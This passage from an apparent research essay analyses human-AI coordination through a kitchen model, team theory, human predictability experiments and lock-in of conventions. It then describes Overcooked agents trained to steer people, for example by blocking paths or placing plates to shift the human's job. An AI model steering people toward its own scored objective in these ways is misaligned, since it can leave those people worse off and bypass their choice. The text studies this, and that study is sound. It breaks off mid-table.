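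Either way, the predictions became more accurate even though no system was trying to make people predictable. An increase in people's predictability after they start using an AI system doesn't by itself show that the system has learned to change them. Removing the incentive from an agent's training also doesn't guarantee that people will keep their old habits.

A firm could still turn an accidental effect into a lasting policy by selecting predictions for accuracy. The two fixed predictions were about equally accurate in the first round, but by the fifth, "both boxes" was right about 69 percent of the time and "only Box B" about 49 percent. A firm that then kept the more accurate prediction would choose "both boxes", which left participants with $0 or $1 per round, instead of "only Box B", which gave them $3 or $4.

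## Whether a partner's variation is noise or information

Making a person more predictable can raise or lower the joint reward, depending on why the person's behavior varied. A cook may make extra soup on some evenings on a whim, or because more diners have come in. An agent that can't see the dining room can't tell which. If it gets the cook to make the same amount every evening, it may remove noise or the only information the pair had about the diners.

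The argument that some fixed behavior is always at least as good as a variable one assumes that the human's variation is unrelated to the state of the task. It therefore does not apply to a cook who watches the diners and adjusts to them.

### How responsive the human should be

Suppose a kitchen serves 20 diners on an average evening. Let θ be the number of diners minus 20, with variance σ². The cook sees θ and makes 20 + kθ soups, where k is the cook's responsiveness. With k = 1 the cook makes one soup per diner, and with k = 0 the cook always makes 20 soups. The agent must set out the plates before it sees the diners or the soups, so it does best to set out the average number, 20.

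The pair loses points when the soups do not match the diners and when the plates do not match the soups. Suppose both losses grow with the square of the mismatch, and a mismatch with the plates counts λ times as much as one with the diners. The average loss is then

(1 − k)²σ² + λk²σ².

A fully responsive cook always makes the right amount of soup, but the pair loses λσ² because the plates don't match. With a rigid cook the plates always match, but the pair loses σ² because the soup doesn't match the diners. To find the best k, set the derivative to zero: −2(1 − k) + 2λk = 0. This gives

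k = 1/(1 + λ),

and the loss is λσ²/(1 + λ), which is always smaller than both σ² and λσ².

| Weight on coordination, λ | Best responsiveness, k | Loss at the best k | Loss if fully responsive | Loss if rigid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2σ² | 0.25σ² | σ² |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75σ² | 3σ² | σ² |

For example, if four extra diners come one evening and λ is 1, a fully responsive cook makes 24 soups for 20 plates, and the pair loses 16 points. The pair also loses 16 with a rigid cook, who makes 20 soups for 24 diners. A cook who makes 22 soups is two short of the diners and two over the plates, so the pair loses only 8.

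An agent with a fully responsive partner therefore has good reason to want a somewhat steadier one, especially when λ is large, but a partner can also be too steady. When λ is 3, the loss falls from 3σ² to 0.75σ² as the cook's responsiveness drops from 1 to 0.25, then rises to σ² if the cook stops responding.

These figures assume that the agent's score includes the diners. If the designers score only whether the plates match the soups, the loss is λk²σ², and the agent does best with a cook who ignores the diners completely.

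Economists have long studied such problems in teams, which *Incentives in Teams* describes as groups of decision makers with a common objective and different information. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) applies team theory, which it traces to Marschak and Radner (1972), to the question of how freely employees should respond to conditions that only they can see. Each employee adapts a task to local conditions, and colleagues must then fit their own work to it. With two tasks, two employees and no communication, the paper's formula for the best responsiveness reduces to 1/(1 + λ).

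If each of n tasks has its own employee, the formula becomes 1/(1 + λ(n − 1)). With λ at 1, an employee should follow half of each local change when one colleague depends on the result, but only a fifth when four do. Dessein and Santos's extreme case is the assembly line, where firms script each worker's movements because all the tasks have to be synchronized.

They also give an example from camera design at Kodak. Separate groups worked on different parts of a camera at the same time and changed their designs without telling one another. Many of the changes were improvements, but the finished parts usually did not fit together. Even well-informed variation can lower the joint result if partners can't see it.

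### Two cooks who look alike

If the cook also varies the amount of soup at random, with variance τ², the loss rises by (1 + λ)τ², because the random part worsens the match with both the diners and the plates. Removing this randomness always lowers the loss in this model, although some randomness can help a group abandon a poor convention.

The difficulty is that random and informed variation can look the same to the agent. Compare two cooks when λ is 1:

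| Cook | Variance of the soups | Present loss | Loss if the cook always makes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows half of each change in diners | 0.25σ² | 0.5σ² | σ² |
| Ignores the diners and varies at random | 0.25σ² | 1.5σ² | σ² |

An agent that sees only how much the soups vary cannot distinguish the cook who watches the diners from the random cook. Stabilizing the first doubles the loss, while stabilizing the second cuts it by a third. The stability reward in Wang and colleagues' SILI algorithm cannot distinguish them either, since it penalizes a partner's change of strategy whatever the reason. If the score includes the diners, the agent could find out by getting the cook to stop varying the soup for a while and comparing the results, but it would lose points during the trial if the cook had been watching the diners.

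An agent that waits to see the soups before setting out the plates doesn't have to solve this problem, because it can match the plates to the soups with either cook. This is a strong argument for agents that adapt, because they can benefit from a person's information without knowing that the person has it.

### What changes when the agent can see

If the agent also sees θ, the number of diners, the cook can adjust to every change and the agent can still set out the right number of plates, so the pair loses nothing. The same is true if the agent sees the soups before setting out the plates. Similarly, in Dessein and Santos's model, employees can report either their local conditions or their chosen actions with the same result, because a colleague can work out one from the other.

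Communication often fails, however. Suppose the cook's message reaches the agent with probability q, and the cook never knows whether it arrived. Only the missed messages cause a mismatch with the plates, so λ(1 − q) replaces λ in the formulas. With λ at 3, the results are:

| Chance that the message arrives, q | Best responsiveness | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.75σ² |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60σ² |
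| 90% | 0.77 | 0.23σ² |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Raising q from 0 to 50 percent reduces the loss by 0.15σ², and raising it from 50 to 100 percent reduces it by another 0.60σ². Part of this reduction comes from the cook responding more freely as the messages become more reliable. If the cook kept k at 0.25, the loss would still be 0.56σ² with perfect communication. With a rigid cook, better communication does not reduce the loss at all. An agent that has already stabilized its partner may therefore benefit little from better sensors, even though they would be very useful with a more responsive partner.

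Dessein and Santos find a similar pattern in firms. Flexible jobs, broad responsibilities and frequent communication make one another more valuable, so firms tend to be either rigid and specialized or highly adaptive. Firms in between tend to do worse than either, unless each further broadening of jobs costs the firm more than the last.

An agent may also have too little attention to follow everything its partner does. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, conclude that an organization with scarce attention should let only a few tasks adapt and coordinate the others with a fixed plan. The kitchen model shows why. Suppose the cook has two separate jobs of this kind, each with λ = 3, and the agent can watch either one job all the time or each job half the time. The total loss is 0.60σ² + 0.60σ² = 1.20σ² if the agent splits its attention, but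 only 0 + 0.75σ² = 0.75σ² if it watches one job. The pair therefore does better if the cook responds freely in the job the agent watches and stays fairly steady in the other.

In all these cases the cook reports honestly. *When does coordination require centralization* (2008) looks at division managers who have their own interests and can distort their reports. A greater need for coordination improves communication between divisions but worsens communication with headquarters. People whose interests differ from what an agent is scored on might similarly tell it less if it used their reports to give them orders.

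### How people make themselves predictable

People's actions often vary less when they have to coordinate with someone. In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), the psychologist Cordula Vesper and colleagues asked pairs to time key presses in a task where each person chose between two responses. In two experiments the partners tried to press at the same moment, and in a third, in close succession. In all three, people's timing varied less than when they did the task alone. The less it varied, the better the pairs coordinated.

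Pairs with less variable timing coordinated better when they were trying to coordinate, but not when they did independent tasks side by side. Speed might have explained this link, because people tended to respond faster when they worked together, and faster responses usually vary less. But the link held after the researchers controlled for speed. These are correlations across pairs, so they do not by themselves prove that steadier timing caused the better coordination.

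A follow-up experiment tested whether people still reduce their variability when they can see each other. Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013), in *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, had 12 pairs steer cursors around an obstacle to a target, trying to arrive at the same time. In one condition, a cardboard screen hid each person's movements from their partner, while in the other, both could see the whole scene. People moved faster and with less variable timing when they could not see their partner.

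The partners arrived equally close together whether or not a screen hid them from each other, although the researchers had expected them to do better without it. Steadier timing went with better coordination only when the screen was up. The researchers then paired each person's movement with one the partner had made on a different trial. This increased the gap between arrivals more when the partners had been able to see each other, which suggests that they were adjusting to each other's movements in the moment.

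The experiment was small, with only 12 pairs, but its results fit the responsiveness model. People kept their timing steady when their partner had no other way to anticipate it, and let it vary more when their partner could watch them.

People don't always keep steadier time when they act together. *Combining Phase Advancement and Period Correction Explains Rushing during Joint Rhythmic Activities* reports that people's timing varied more when they drummed with a partner than when they drummed alone. Drummers hear a continuous stream of beats and can keep adjusting to each other, whereas Vesper's key-press experiments deliberately left out such continuous information.

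People can also make one part of their behavior steadier without simplifying the rest. *Making oneself predictable in linguistic interactions* compared people who worked together to produce definitions with people who produced them alone. Those working together varied less in how long they waited before starting a turn, but other participants found the content of the joint definitions harder to predict. The researchers think differences in task difficulty probably explain the result for content. The steadier timing may still have helped each speaker know when to speak.

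### Helping and hindering

The experiments by Vesper's team compare working together with working alone, so part of the change could come from having another person in the room. Glover and Dixon (2017), in *The Role of Predictability in Cooperative and Competitive Joint Action*, avoided this problem by giving pairs the same task with different goals. After a tone, one person pressed a key whenever they liked, and the other had to press a second key as soon as possible afterward. In some blocks the first person tried to help the other respond quickly, and in others they tried to slow the other down.

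The analysis covered 32 pairs:

| | When helping | When hindering |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before the first press | 1.13 seconds | 2.97 seconds |
| Standard deviation of that time | 0.31 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Partner's average response time | 0.199 seconds | 0.232 seconds |

Glover and Dixon also estimated how likely the first press was at each moment, given that it had not come yet. They converted this chance into bits, so a press scored higher when the partner had less reason to expect it. The average was 7.92 bits when people were helping and 10.72 when they were hindering.

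This measure accounted for the difference in the partner's speed. Once the researchers included it, adding whether the pair was cooperating or competing, or how widely the first person's presses were spread, did not improve their predictions. In another experiment, a drawing of a hand replaced the first person, and unpredictable timing slowed people in much the same way, so body language could not explain the effect.

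The person pressing first had no information that would have made it useful to vary the timing from trial to trial, so being predictable had no drawback when the two were cooperating. In the kitchen model, this corresponds to measuring the loss from mismatched plates when there are no diners to serve.

### Variable but predictable partners

A partner can vary a lot and still be easy to predict. Suppose a cook in the two-job kitchen alternates between fetching and plating. This cook does each job half the time, like the coin-tosser, but an agent that knows the pattern averages 8 points instead of 5. The agent would also average 8 with the coin-tosser if the coin-tosser announced every result.

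Sabu, Curioni and colleagues (2020), in *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?*, tested this difference with people. A participant and a lab assistant sat on opposite sides of a table, holding handles connected by an elastic band. A screen hid each person's movements from the other. They had to hit eight targets in sequence, one per second, landing at the same time. The band pulled harder when their targets were farther apart. For some participants, the assistant's targets made the pull vary widely, while for others they kept it nearly constant.

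The researchers ran three experiments, each with about 40 people. In one, the assistant followed a new sequence every time the participant repeated theirs, so the pull was unpredictable. In another, the assistant repeated the same sequence, so the participant could learn it. In the remaining one, the pull's strength followed a pattern but its direction kept changing.

| What the participant could predict | Error with a highly variable partner | Error with a steadier partner | Timing gap with a highly variable partner | Timing gap with a steadier partner |
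|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the pull | 1.03 cm | 0.86 cm | 0.100 s | 0.092 s |
| Its strength only | 0.88 cm | 0.84 cm | 0.102 s | 0.097 s |
| Its strength and direction | 0.85 cm | 0.88 cm | 0.107 s | 0.101 s |

The highly variable partner made people clearly less accurate only when they could predict nothing about the pull. When they could predict it fully, that partner was about as easy to work with as the steady one, even though the difference in variability between the two partners was larger than in the unpredictable experiment. People made larger errors on stronger pulls when the partner was unpredictable, but slightly smaller errors on stronger pulls when it was fully predictable, which suggests that they had learned to prepare for the pull.

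Unpredictability, then, rather than variety, reduced accuracy. But even when the pull was fully predictable, people with the highly variable partner were about 6 milliseconds further from their partner's timing than people with the steadier one. This difference was statistically reliable and almost as large as the 8-millisecond difference in the unpredictable experiment. Variety may therefore do a little harm by itself, perhaps because handling a changing pull takes effort even when people know what is coming.

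The comparison between experiments is also imperfect because different people took part in each, and they repeated each sequence ten times with the unpredictable partner but five times with the others. People with the variable but predictable partner were no more accurate overall than people with the steady one, although Sabu and colleagues suggest that such a partner helps people learn a wider range of movements.

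More recent studies differ on how much predicting a partner matters in physical tasks. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) modeled physically connected pairs moving together and found that uncertainty about the timing of a partner's movements was critical to how they coordinated. In *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction*, Putra and Kano (2026) studied 64 pairs taking turns to hit a ball and found that success depended most on how well players anticipated the outcome of their own actions. In such a task, a more predictable partner may help less than better control of one's own shots.

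### What a simpler policy loses on its own

In the kitchen model, a cook who ignores the diners makes the wrong amount of soup however well the agent does its job. Wu and Sims found that software learners earned lower rewards under a stronger penalty on policy complexity. Those results reflect only this kind of loss, because each learner crossed the frozen lake or the cliff edge alone, with no partner to benefit from its simplicity.

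A simpler policy did have one advantage when the layout changed. Wu and Sims moved each learner through a series of 20 related layouts, with 100 practice rounds in each. Learners with little or no penalty adapted closely to each layout, and their rewards dropped sharply when it changed. Learners with a stronger penalty had a smaller drop, but they earned less by the end of each layout. With the strongest penalties, rewards sometimes rose after a change, but Wu and Sims warn that this may only mean the learners were still improving when the previous layout ended.

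These tasks were small simulations, and the model has not yet been tested against human choices. Still, a similar trade-off could apply to a person whom an agent has trained into simple habits. The habits might work fairly well in a new kitchen, but they would bring less reward in any kitchen the person had time to learn.

The penalty simplified behavior more in some parts of the grid than in others. Wu and Sims assume that a decision takes longer the more it departs from the learner's usual mix of actions. As the penalty rose, the predicted decision times fell across most of the grid but stayed high near the holes and along the narrow path above the cliff. The learners fell back on habit where mistakes did little harm, but kept responding to their position where mistakes were serious.

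A simpler partner raises the joint reward only if the gain in coordination exceeds this loss. In the kitchen model, when a fully responsive cook becomes rigid, the pair loses σ² because the soup no longer matches the number of diners, and gains λσ² because the plates now match the soup. When λ is 0.25, the pair ends up 0.75σ² worse off. When λ is 3, it ends up 2σ² better off, but it would gain another 0.25σ² if the cook still followed a quarter of each change in the number of diners.

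## How a convention becomes fixed in repeated play

People adjust to their partners as well as to their circumstances. Over many rounds, each partner learns what to expect from the other, and the pair settles on a convention, which may not be the best one. Lock-in occurs when a better convention exists but the pair keeps its current one because they would lose too much by switching.

### What it costs to switch

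In the two-job kitchen, the pair earns 10 points if the agent plates and the human fetches, 6 if they swap jobs, and nothing if both do the same job. Suppose they started with the 6-point convention by chance and have used it for n rounds. Neither can gain by changing jobs alone, because the pair would then earn nothing.

Suppose also that the human uses fictitious play, as in Loftin and Oliehoek's example, and so picks the best response to how often the agent has done each job so far.

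To reach the 10-point convention, the agent has to start plating and keep plating while the human is still doing the same. After m such rounds, the agent has plated in a share q = m/(n + m) of all rounds. The human expects 10q points from fetching and 6(1 − q) from plating, and so switches to fetching once q exceeds 0.375. This requires

m > 0.6n.

The pair earns nothing in those m rounds and 10 points in each round after them. If R rounds remain when the agent starts, switching earns more points only if 10(R − m) > 6R, or R > 2.5m.

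| Rounds already played, n | Rounds at 0 points, m | Fewest remaining rounds for switching to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 |
| 20 | 13 | 33 |
| 100 | 61 | 153 |

Switching conventions increases the pair's reward only if the rounds left are at least about one and a half times as many as the rounds already played. In a partnership of 100 rounds, the agent can still gain by switching after round 39, when the pair would earn 370 points in the remaining rounds instead of 366 under the old convention. After round 40, switching no longer helps. If the agent had started plating after the first round, the pair would have earned 980 points in the other 99 rounds instead of 594.

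A good convention is even harder to leave than a poor one. To move a human from the 10-point convention to the 6-point one, the agent would have to fetch for more than 5n/3 rounds, or 34 rounds after a history of 20. A long history therefore makes either convention hard to leave, which helps the pair only if they began with the better one.

These figures grow without limit because the human gives every past round equal weight. A human who remembers only the last 20 rounds would switch after the agent had plated 8 times in a row, however long the pair had worked together. Switching would then be worthwhile with 21 rounds left. If the agent could propose the change and the human agreed, the pair would lose no rounds.

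### Why predictability deepens lock-in

An agent that always fetches gives the human no reason to expect anything else, and each additional round of fetching adds 0.6 rounds to the plating later needed to change the human's mind. If the agent had plated in 4 of the first 20 rounds, it would need only 6 more rounds of plating instead of 13. Those 4 rounds would have lost the pair 24 points, but the pair would gain 70 by earning 10 points instead of nothing in each of the 7 rounds saved. If the agent never switched to plating, the 24 points would be wasted.

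A less predictable human earns the pair fewer points under either convention, but is slightly easier to move to the better one. For example, a human who picks a job at random in 20 percent of rounds fetches 10 percent of the time while the pair uses the 6-point convention. The pair then averages 5.4 points per round under that convention and would average 9 under the better one. While the agent waits for the human to switch, the pair averages 1 point per round instead of 0. After 20 rounds of history, switching is worthwhile if at least 29 rounds remain, compared with 33 for a perfectly steady human.

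Steady partners also learn less about their alternatives. If the agent doesn't know the payoff table, it can discover the 10-point convention only in a round when it plates and the human fetches. Two perfectly regular partners never have such a round. If each independently departs from their current convention in 10 percent of rounds, such a round occurs once every 100 rounds on average.

An agent that stabilizes its partner risks fixing the pair in a worse convention. Suppose a human has been tossing a coin to choose between fetching and plating. If the agent gets the human to plate every time, its expected reward rises from 5 points per round to 6. But this moves the pair further from the 10-point convention, because the human would otherwise still have fetched half the time. An agent with a stability reward like SILI's has a further reason not to switch to the better convention, because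 switching would count as a change of strategy.

### Leading a teammate with a short memory

Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, work out how an agent should move a partner from one convention to another. The partner remembers the agent's last few actions, expects the agent to repeat them with the same frequencies, and picks the best response. With probability ε, it acts at random instead. The agent knows this rule, cannot talk to the partner, and wants the highest total reward over a long game.

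One of their games has these shared payoffs:

| | Teammate plays b0 | Teammate plays b1 | Teammate plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Agent plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has been playing a0 and b0 for 25 points a round and could earn 40 with a2 and b2. Suppose the teammate remembers only the agent's last action and never acts at random. If the agent switches directly to a2, the pair earns nothing in the next round and 40 in every round after that. If the agent plays a1 first, the pair earns 10 and the teammate moves to b1. The agent can then play a2 for 33, after which the teammate moves to b2 and the pair earns 40. Compared with earning 40 in every round, and counting the 15 points lost in the starting round, the direct switch loses 55 points and the detour loses 52, so the detour is better even though it takes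 one round longer.

With a memory of three actions, the teammate takes longer to respond. If the agent jumps straight to a2, it earns nothing for two rounds before the teammate moves to b2, for a total loss of 95 points. On the detour, the agent plays a1 twice and then a2 three times before the teammate reaches b2, for a total loss of 96. The paper gives 106 for the detour because it counts the starting round as a loss of 25 instead of 15, but the jump loses less either way. With the longer memory, leaving the old convention loses 95 points instead of 52.

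Games in which a detour is better are common when the players have many actions. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of each size for a teammate with a memory of one. With three actions per player, 44 of the games had at least one starting point from which the agent should not go straight to the best action, compared with 928 of the games with ten actions.

When the teammate acts at random with probability ε, the agent expects (1 − ε) times the payoff it is aiming for, plus ε times the average payoff of its own action. In another of the paper's games, the action that can earn the best payoff, 100, averages 84.5 over the teammate's four possible actions. A different action can earn at most 99 but averages 86.75. At ε = 0.3, aiming for 100 is slightly better. At ε = 0.4, aiming for 100 yields 93.8 on average and aiming for 99 yields 94.1. An unpredictable teammate thus lowers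 the expected reward and can also change which convention the agent should try to establish.

Planning the route becomes much harder as the teammate's memory grows. If the agent has x actions, the teammate has y, and the teammate remembers k rounds, the agent has to consider up to xᵏy combinations of recent history and current action. With two actions each and a memory of 20 rounds, there are about 2 million combinations, which a computer can handle easily. With six actions each, as many as a cook has in Overcooked, there are about 22 quadrillion. In 30 seconds on a laptop of the time, the algorithm could solve games with 60 actions per player when the teammate remembered one round, 9 when it remembered three, and 4 when it remembered five.

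A better algorithm may not help much. In *Leading multiple ad hoc teammates in joint action settings* (2011), Agmon and Stone judged that the exponential growth is very likely unavoidable. In *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (2012), they proved that even working out how long the best route can be is NP-hard once the teammate's memory exceeds one action, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. An agent leading a person with a long memory through a task with many actions would therefore have to rely on approximations.

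The agent in these studies also knows exactly how its teammate responds, an advantage it would not have with people. Stone and colleagues leave for later work the case where the agent is unsure how much the teammate remembers or how randomly the teammate acts.

### Teams that an agent cannot lead

An agent with one teammate of this kind can always reach the best pair of actions eventually, by playing its own action from that pair until the teammate responds, but with two such teammates it may never reach the best combination. In Agmon and Stone's example, the two teammates, B and C, each respond to what the other two players did in the last round.

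| | Agent a0, C plays c0 | Agent a0, C plays c1 | Agent a1, C plays c0 | Agent a1, C plays c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| **B plays b1** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The team starts at a0, b0 and c0, which earns 5 points. The agent can raise the reward to 8 by switching to a1, but it can't get the team to 20. Whatever the agent does, B does best to stay with b0 as long as C plays c0, and C does best to stay with c0 as long as B plays b0. Two cooks with an established routine might keep to it in the same way when a newcomer joins, even if all three wanted the best result.

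The agent's best plan is then to lead the team to the best result it can reach, which may be a repeating cycle of actions. More leaders can help. If the designer controlled B and C instead of the first player, they could go straight to 20. But Agmon and Stone show that a team with at least two members who only respond to the others may be unable to reach its best result, however many leaders it has. A longer memory can make the best result reachable in some games and unreachable in others.

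A wrong guess about a teammate can also leave a team permanently stuck with a low score. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) describes a team of four in which two members only respond to the others. The agent is trying to lead, but doesn't know whether the remaining member is also trying to lead or only responds. If the agent wrongly assumes that this member only responds, the two leaders' moves don't fit together, and the other two members fall into a cycle in which the team alternates between 1 and 6 points. Nothing the leaders do afterward can break the cycle, so the team averages 3.5 points per round when it could have earned 20.

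Agmon and colleagues call such a choice a point of no return. Their algorithm compares long-run rewards first and uses the losses along the way only to break ties. If the agent in the example thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the fourth member is a leader, acting on that belief gives a long-run average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7 points per round, compared with 6.8 for the alternative. In the kitchen, where the human eventually responds to the agent's actions, a wrong first move loses some rounds but does not rule out the better convention.

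### Steering people in Overcooked

The teammates in these games respond only to what the agent has done before. In a real kitchen, an agent can also change how easy each job is for its partner. Suppose the agent keeps the plates where the human can hardly reach them, so the human expects only 1 point from plating instead of 6. If the old convention has lasted n rounds, the human then switches to fetching after more than 0.1n further rounds. The wait falls from 13 rounds to 3 when n is 20, and from 61 to 11 when n is 100.

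*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) describes Overcooked agents that learned tactics of this kind offline, meaning from a fixed set of recordings without further play. The first agent learned from 25 long games between pairs of people. Hong and colleagues then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double in Asymmetric Advantages if the human delivered it, and in Forced Coordination if it contained only tomatoes.

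In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near the person and go to collect ingredients. In one game shown in the paper, the person put down an onion, took the plate and served the soup. The agent's plan combined two things that players had done in the recordings. Some had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. No player in the recordings had used a plate to influence a partner.

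A second agent also estimated the person's current strategy from recent play. It played in Counter Circuit and in a more open version of Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can get in each other's way. Tomato soups again counted double. When the person seemed headed for the onions, the agent blocked the path. Once the person turned toward the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

Ten people tested the agents, playing a total of 30 games of 400 steps with each agent in each kitchen. The first agent scored higher than agents that imitated recorded players, and higher than one trained with Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play method. The second scored higher than an agent that saw the same history but did not learn to summarize the partner's strategy, and much higher than a version of LILI.

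To test whether people had changed their behavior, Hong and colleagues also paired the second agent and its rivals with a scripted cook that always picked up onions, whatever its partner did. With this cook, all of the agents scored about the same. The second agent's advantage with people therefore came from how people responded to it, not from doing its own share of the work better.

The researchers also report that the pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence because every game starts with empty pots, so earnings would rise somewhat with any partner. The games were too short to show whether people kept their new habits.

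The steering agent outscored one trained to cope with varied partners, which challenges the view that an agent should only adapt. However, Hong and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the agent could succeed only by changing its partner's behavior. They did not compare steering with telling people which soups were worth more, which might have worked equally well. They also warn that an agent with the wrong objective could make people perform worse. A higher score does not necessarily mean that the person benefits from the change.

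### Rewarding an agent for steering

*Beyond Partner Diversity* builds steering into the agent's training reward, in a method called Influence-Based Team Steering. The researchers first train five simulated teams, giving each member a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A separate network then learns to look at the last 20 steps of play and estimate which of the five teams the play most resembles. If p(m) is the estimated resemblance to team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

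Q = Σ p(m) S(m).

The agent gets a bonus whenever Q rises over the next ten steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two teams, with scores of 1 and 0.4. Q is 0.70 when play resembles both teams equally, and it rises to 0.88 if play comes to resemble the better team with probability 0.8. The training multiplies this rise of 0.18 by 0.5 and adds the result, 0.09, to the agent's reward.

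Rewarding a particular cooperative act, such as handing over an item, can lower a team's score. The researchers tested a handoff bonus in simulated teams of three, in a kitchen called Pipeline where the cooks have to pass onions along a chain to reach the pot. Agents with this bonus averaged 48 points, compared with 105 for agents with no bonus and 156 for agents with the bonus for useful follow-ups. In some runs the agents settled firmly on a convention of passing items back and forth to collect the handoff bonus, and they made little soup.

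Thirty people took part in the human study. Ten each played with a machine partner, and the other twenty formed ten pairs that each played with a machine as a third cook. Everyone played 400-step games in three kitchens with three machine partners, and nobody could talk. The rival agents, MEP and GAMMA, had trained with varied simulated partners but without steering.

| Setting | Steering agent | MEP | GAMMA |
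|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person and one machine | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one machine | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The steering agent's advantage over both rivals was statistically significant in these two settings, but in none of the other four. The researchers note that steering seemed to help most where players have to complete a long chain of steps before they earn anything. The study did not test the same agent without the steering reward, and it compared scores rather than changes in how people played, so it can't show how much of the gain came from steering.

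In the three-player games, people also rated their human teammate, and they trusted that teammate more than the machines, including the steering agent. The steering agent generally got better ratings than the other two machines, so its higher scores do not seem to have lowered people's opinion of it.

### Roles that drift

A pair's division of labor can also change without anyone directing it and without affecting the score. In Cramped Room, for example, people took over more of the deliveries from a fixed agent while the score stayed the same. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that these people were more inclined to finish and deliver a dish than to put onions in the pot.

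The agent had not learned to cause this. It had trained only with copies of itself, and its policy never changed during the study. The people adapted to the agent, moving toward the job they seemed to prefer. Their pay may have contributed, since the bonus was three cents per dish delivered, and some participants might have thought that only the dishes they carried themselves counted.

The flat score could be a sign of lock-in, because better play was possible. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per round, substantially more than the agent and a person did together. Pairs of people, who could both adapt, improved steadily over the same number of rounds. With a fixed partner, a person can learn to fit in but can't get the partner to try a different arrangement. But people are slower and less precise than a trained agent, so the gap to 7.5 dishes may have nothing to do with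 the convention they used. A test for lock-in would need to give some participants a partner that occasionally tried another division of labor.

An agent's incentives may not fully determine which habits people form. If several divisions of labor earn the same score, the agent has no reason to prefer one, and the pair may settle on whichever the human likes or whichever arose first.

### When a little randomness helps

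If predictability can keep a group in a poor arrangement, some unpredictability might free it. Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, with 4,000 people in 230 online groups. Each group formed a network of 20 positions. Every player could choose green, orange or purple at any time, and saw only the colors of the players directly linked to them. The group had five minutes to give every pair of linked players different colors, and everyone earned more if it finished sooner.

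A group can get stuck even when every player is behaving sensibly. If a player's three neighbors are green, orange and purple, any color the player chooses will match one of them, so the player has no reason to change. A solution requires one of the neighbors to change first, which may temporarily create a new conflict for that neighbor.

In most of the groups, Shirado and Christakis replaced three people with simple programs, or bots. Each bot usually picked the color that minimized conflicts with its neighbors, but some chose at random 10 or 30 percent of the time. The researchers placed the bots at the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions, or random ones.

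Only one of the nine combinations clearly helped. When bots that acted randomly 10 percent of the time held the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups solved the problem, with a median time of 103 seconds. Without bots, 20 of 30 groups solved it, with a median time of 232 seconds. The benefit was greatest in networks with few possible solutions.

The bots also changed how people played. In the best-connected positions, bots with no randomness reduced the number of conflicts, but they also made people less random, and the remaining conflicts lasted longer. Bots that were 30 percent random made the whole network less stable. Bots that were 10 percent random led well-connected people to experiment more and people at the edges to experiment less, which helped resolve conflicts even between people who had no link to a bot. The effect was much the same in a further experiment with 340 people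 who knew that some players were bots.

However, the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied participants were with the players around them. In an interview for Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior*, Christakis compared useful noise to genetic mutation, without which a perfectly adapted species would die when its environment changed.

In another condition, with 20 groups, the researchers worked out a solution in advance and fixed three well-connected positions at the colors it required. These positions were perfectly predictable, and the groups did about as well as those with the slightly random bots. So a steady partner can also help a group get unstuck if someone already knows which behavior it should hold. The random bots achieved a similar result without that knowledge, using only local information.

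This affects how far the finding applies to the kitchen, where the agent knows that the 10-point convention is better and so has no need to search at random. If it plated in a random 10 percent of rounds, a human who remembered every round would never switch, because 10 percent is well below the 37.5 percent needed to change the human's mind. The pair would lose 0.6 points per round on average. If the human remembered only the last four rounds, plating in two of them would be enough to make the human try fetching, and the agent would have plated in at least two about 5 percent of the time. The agent could get the same result right away by deliberately plating two rounds in a row.

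Randomness is more useful in the team of three that is stuck at 8 points, because the agent cannot reach 20 by any deliberate plan. One slip is still not enough. If B plays b1 by accident, C responds by moving to c1 just as B returns to b0, and they stay out of step, with payoffs of 4 and 6. A second slip at the right moment gets them to 20, where both have reason to stay, but a slip by the other player sends them back to 8.

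## When the gain is shared and when the human pays

A pair can score more points by changing conventions and still leave the human worse off. In the kitchen examples so far, the human has gained whatever the agent gained. Sagheb and colleagues use a more general model, where the human and the robot each have their own reward function and neither knows the other's. A shared reward is the special case where the two functions are the same.

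### A private cost in the kitchen

Suppose the human's own payoff in the two-job kitchen is the team's score minus c points for each time they fetch onions, and the agent's score omits this penalty. Such a penalty is plausible, since the people in McDonald and Gonzalez's version of Cramped Room drifted away from the onions and toward delivering dishes.

When the human tosses a coin to decide whether to fetch, the agent always plates. The pair averages 5 points and the human fetches in half the rounds, so the human's payoff averages 5 − c/2. The human's payoff is 10 − c if the human always fetches, and 6 if the human always plates and the agent fetches.

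The human therefore does better by always fetching than by tossing a coin if

10 − c > 5 − c/2, or c < 10,

and better than by always plating if

10 − c > 6, or c < 4.

| | Human tosses a coin | Human always fetches | Human always plates |
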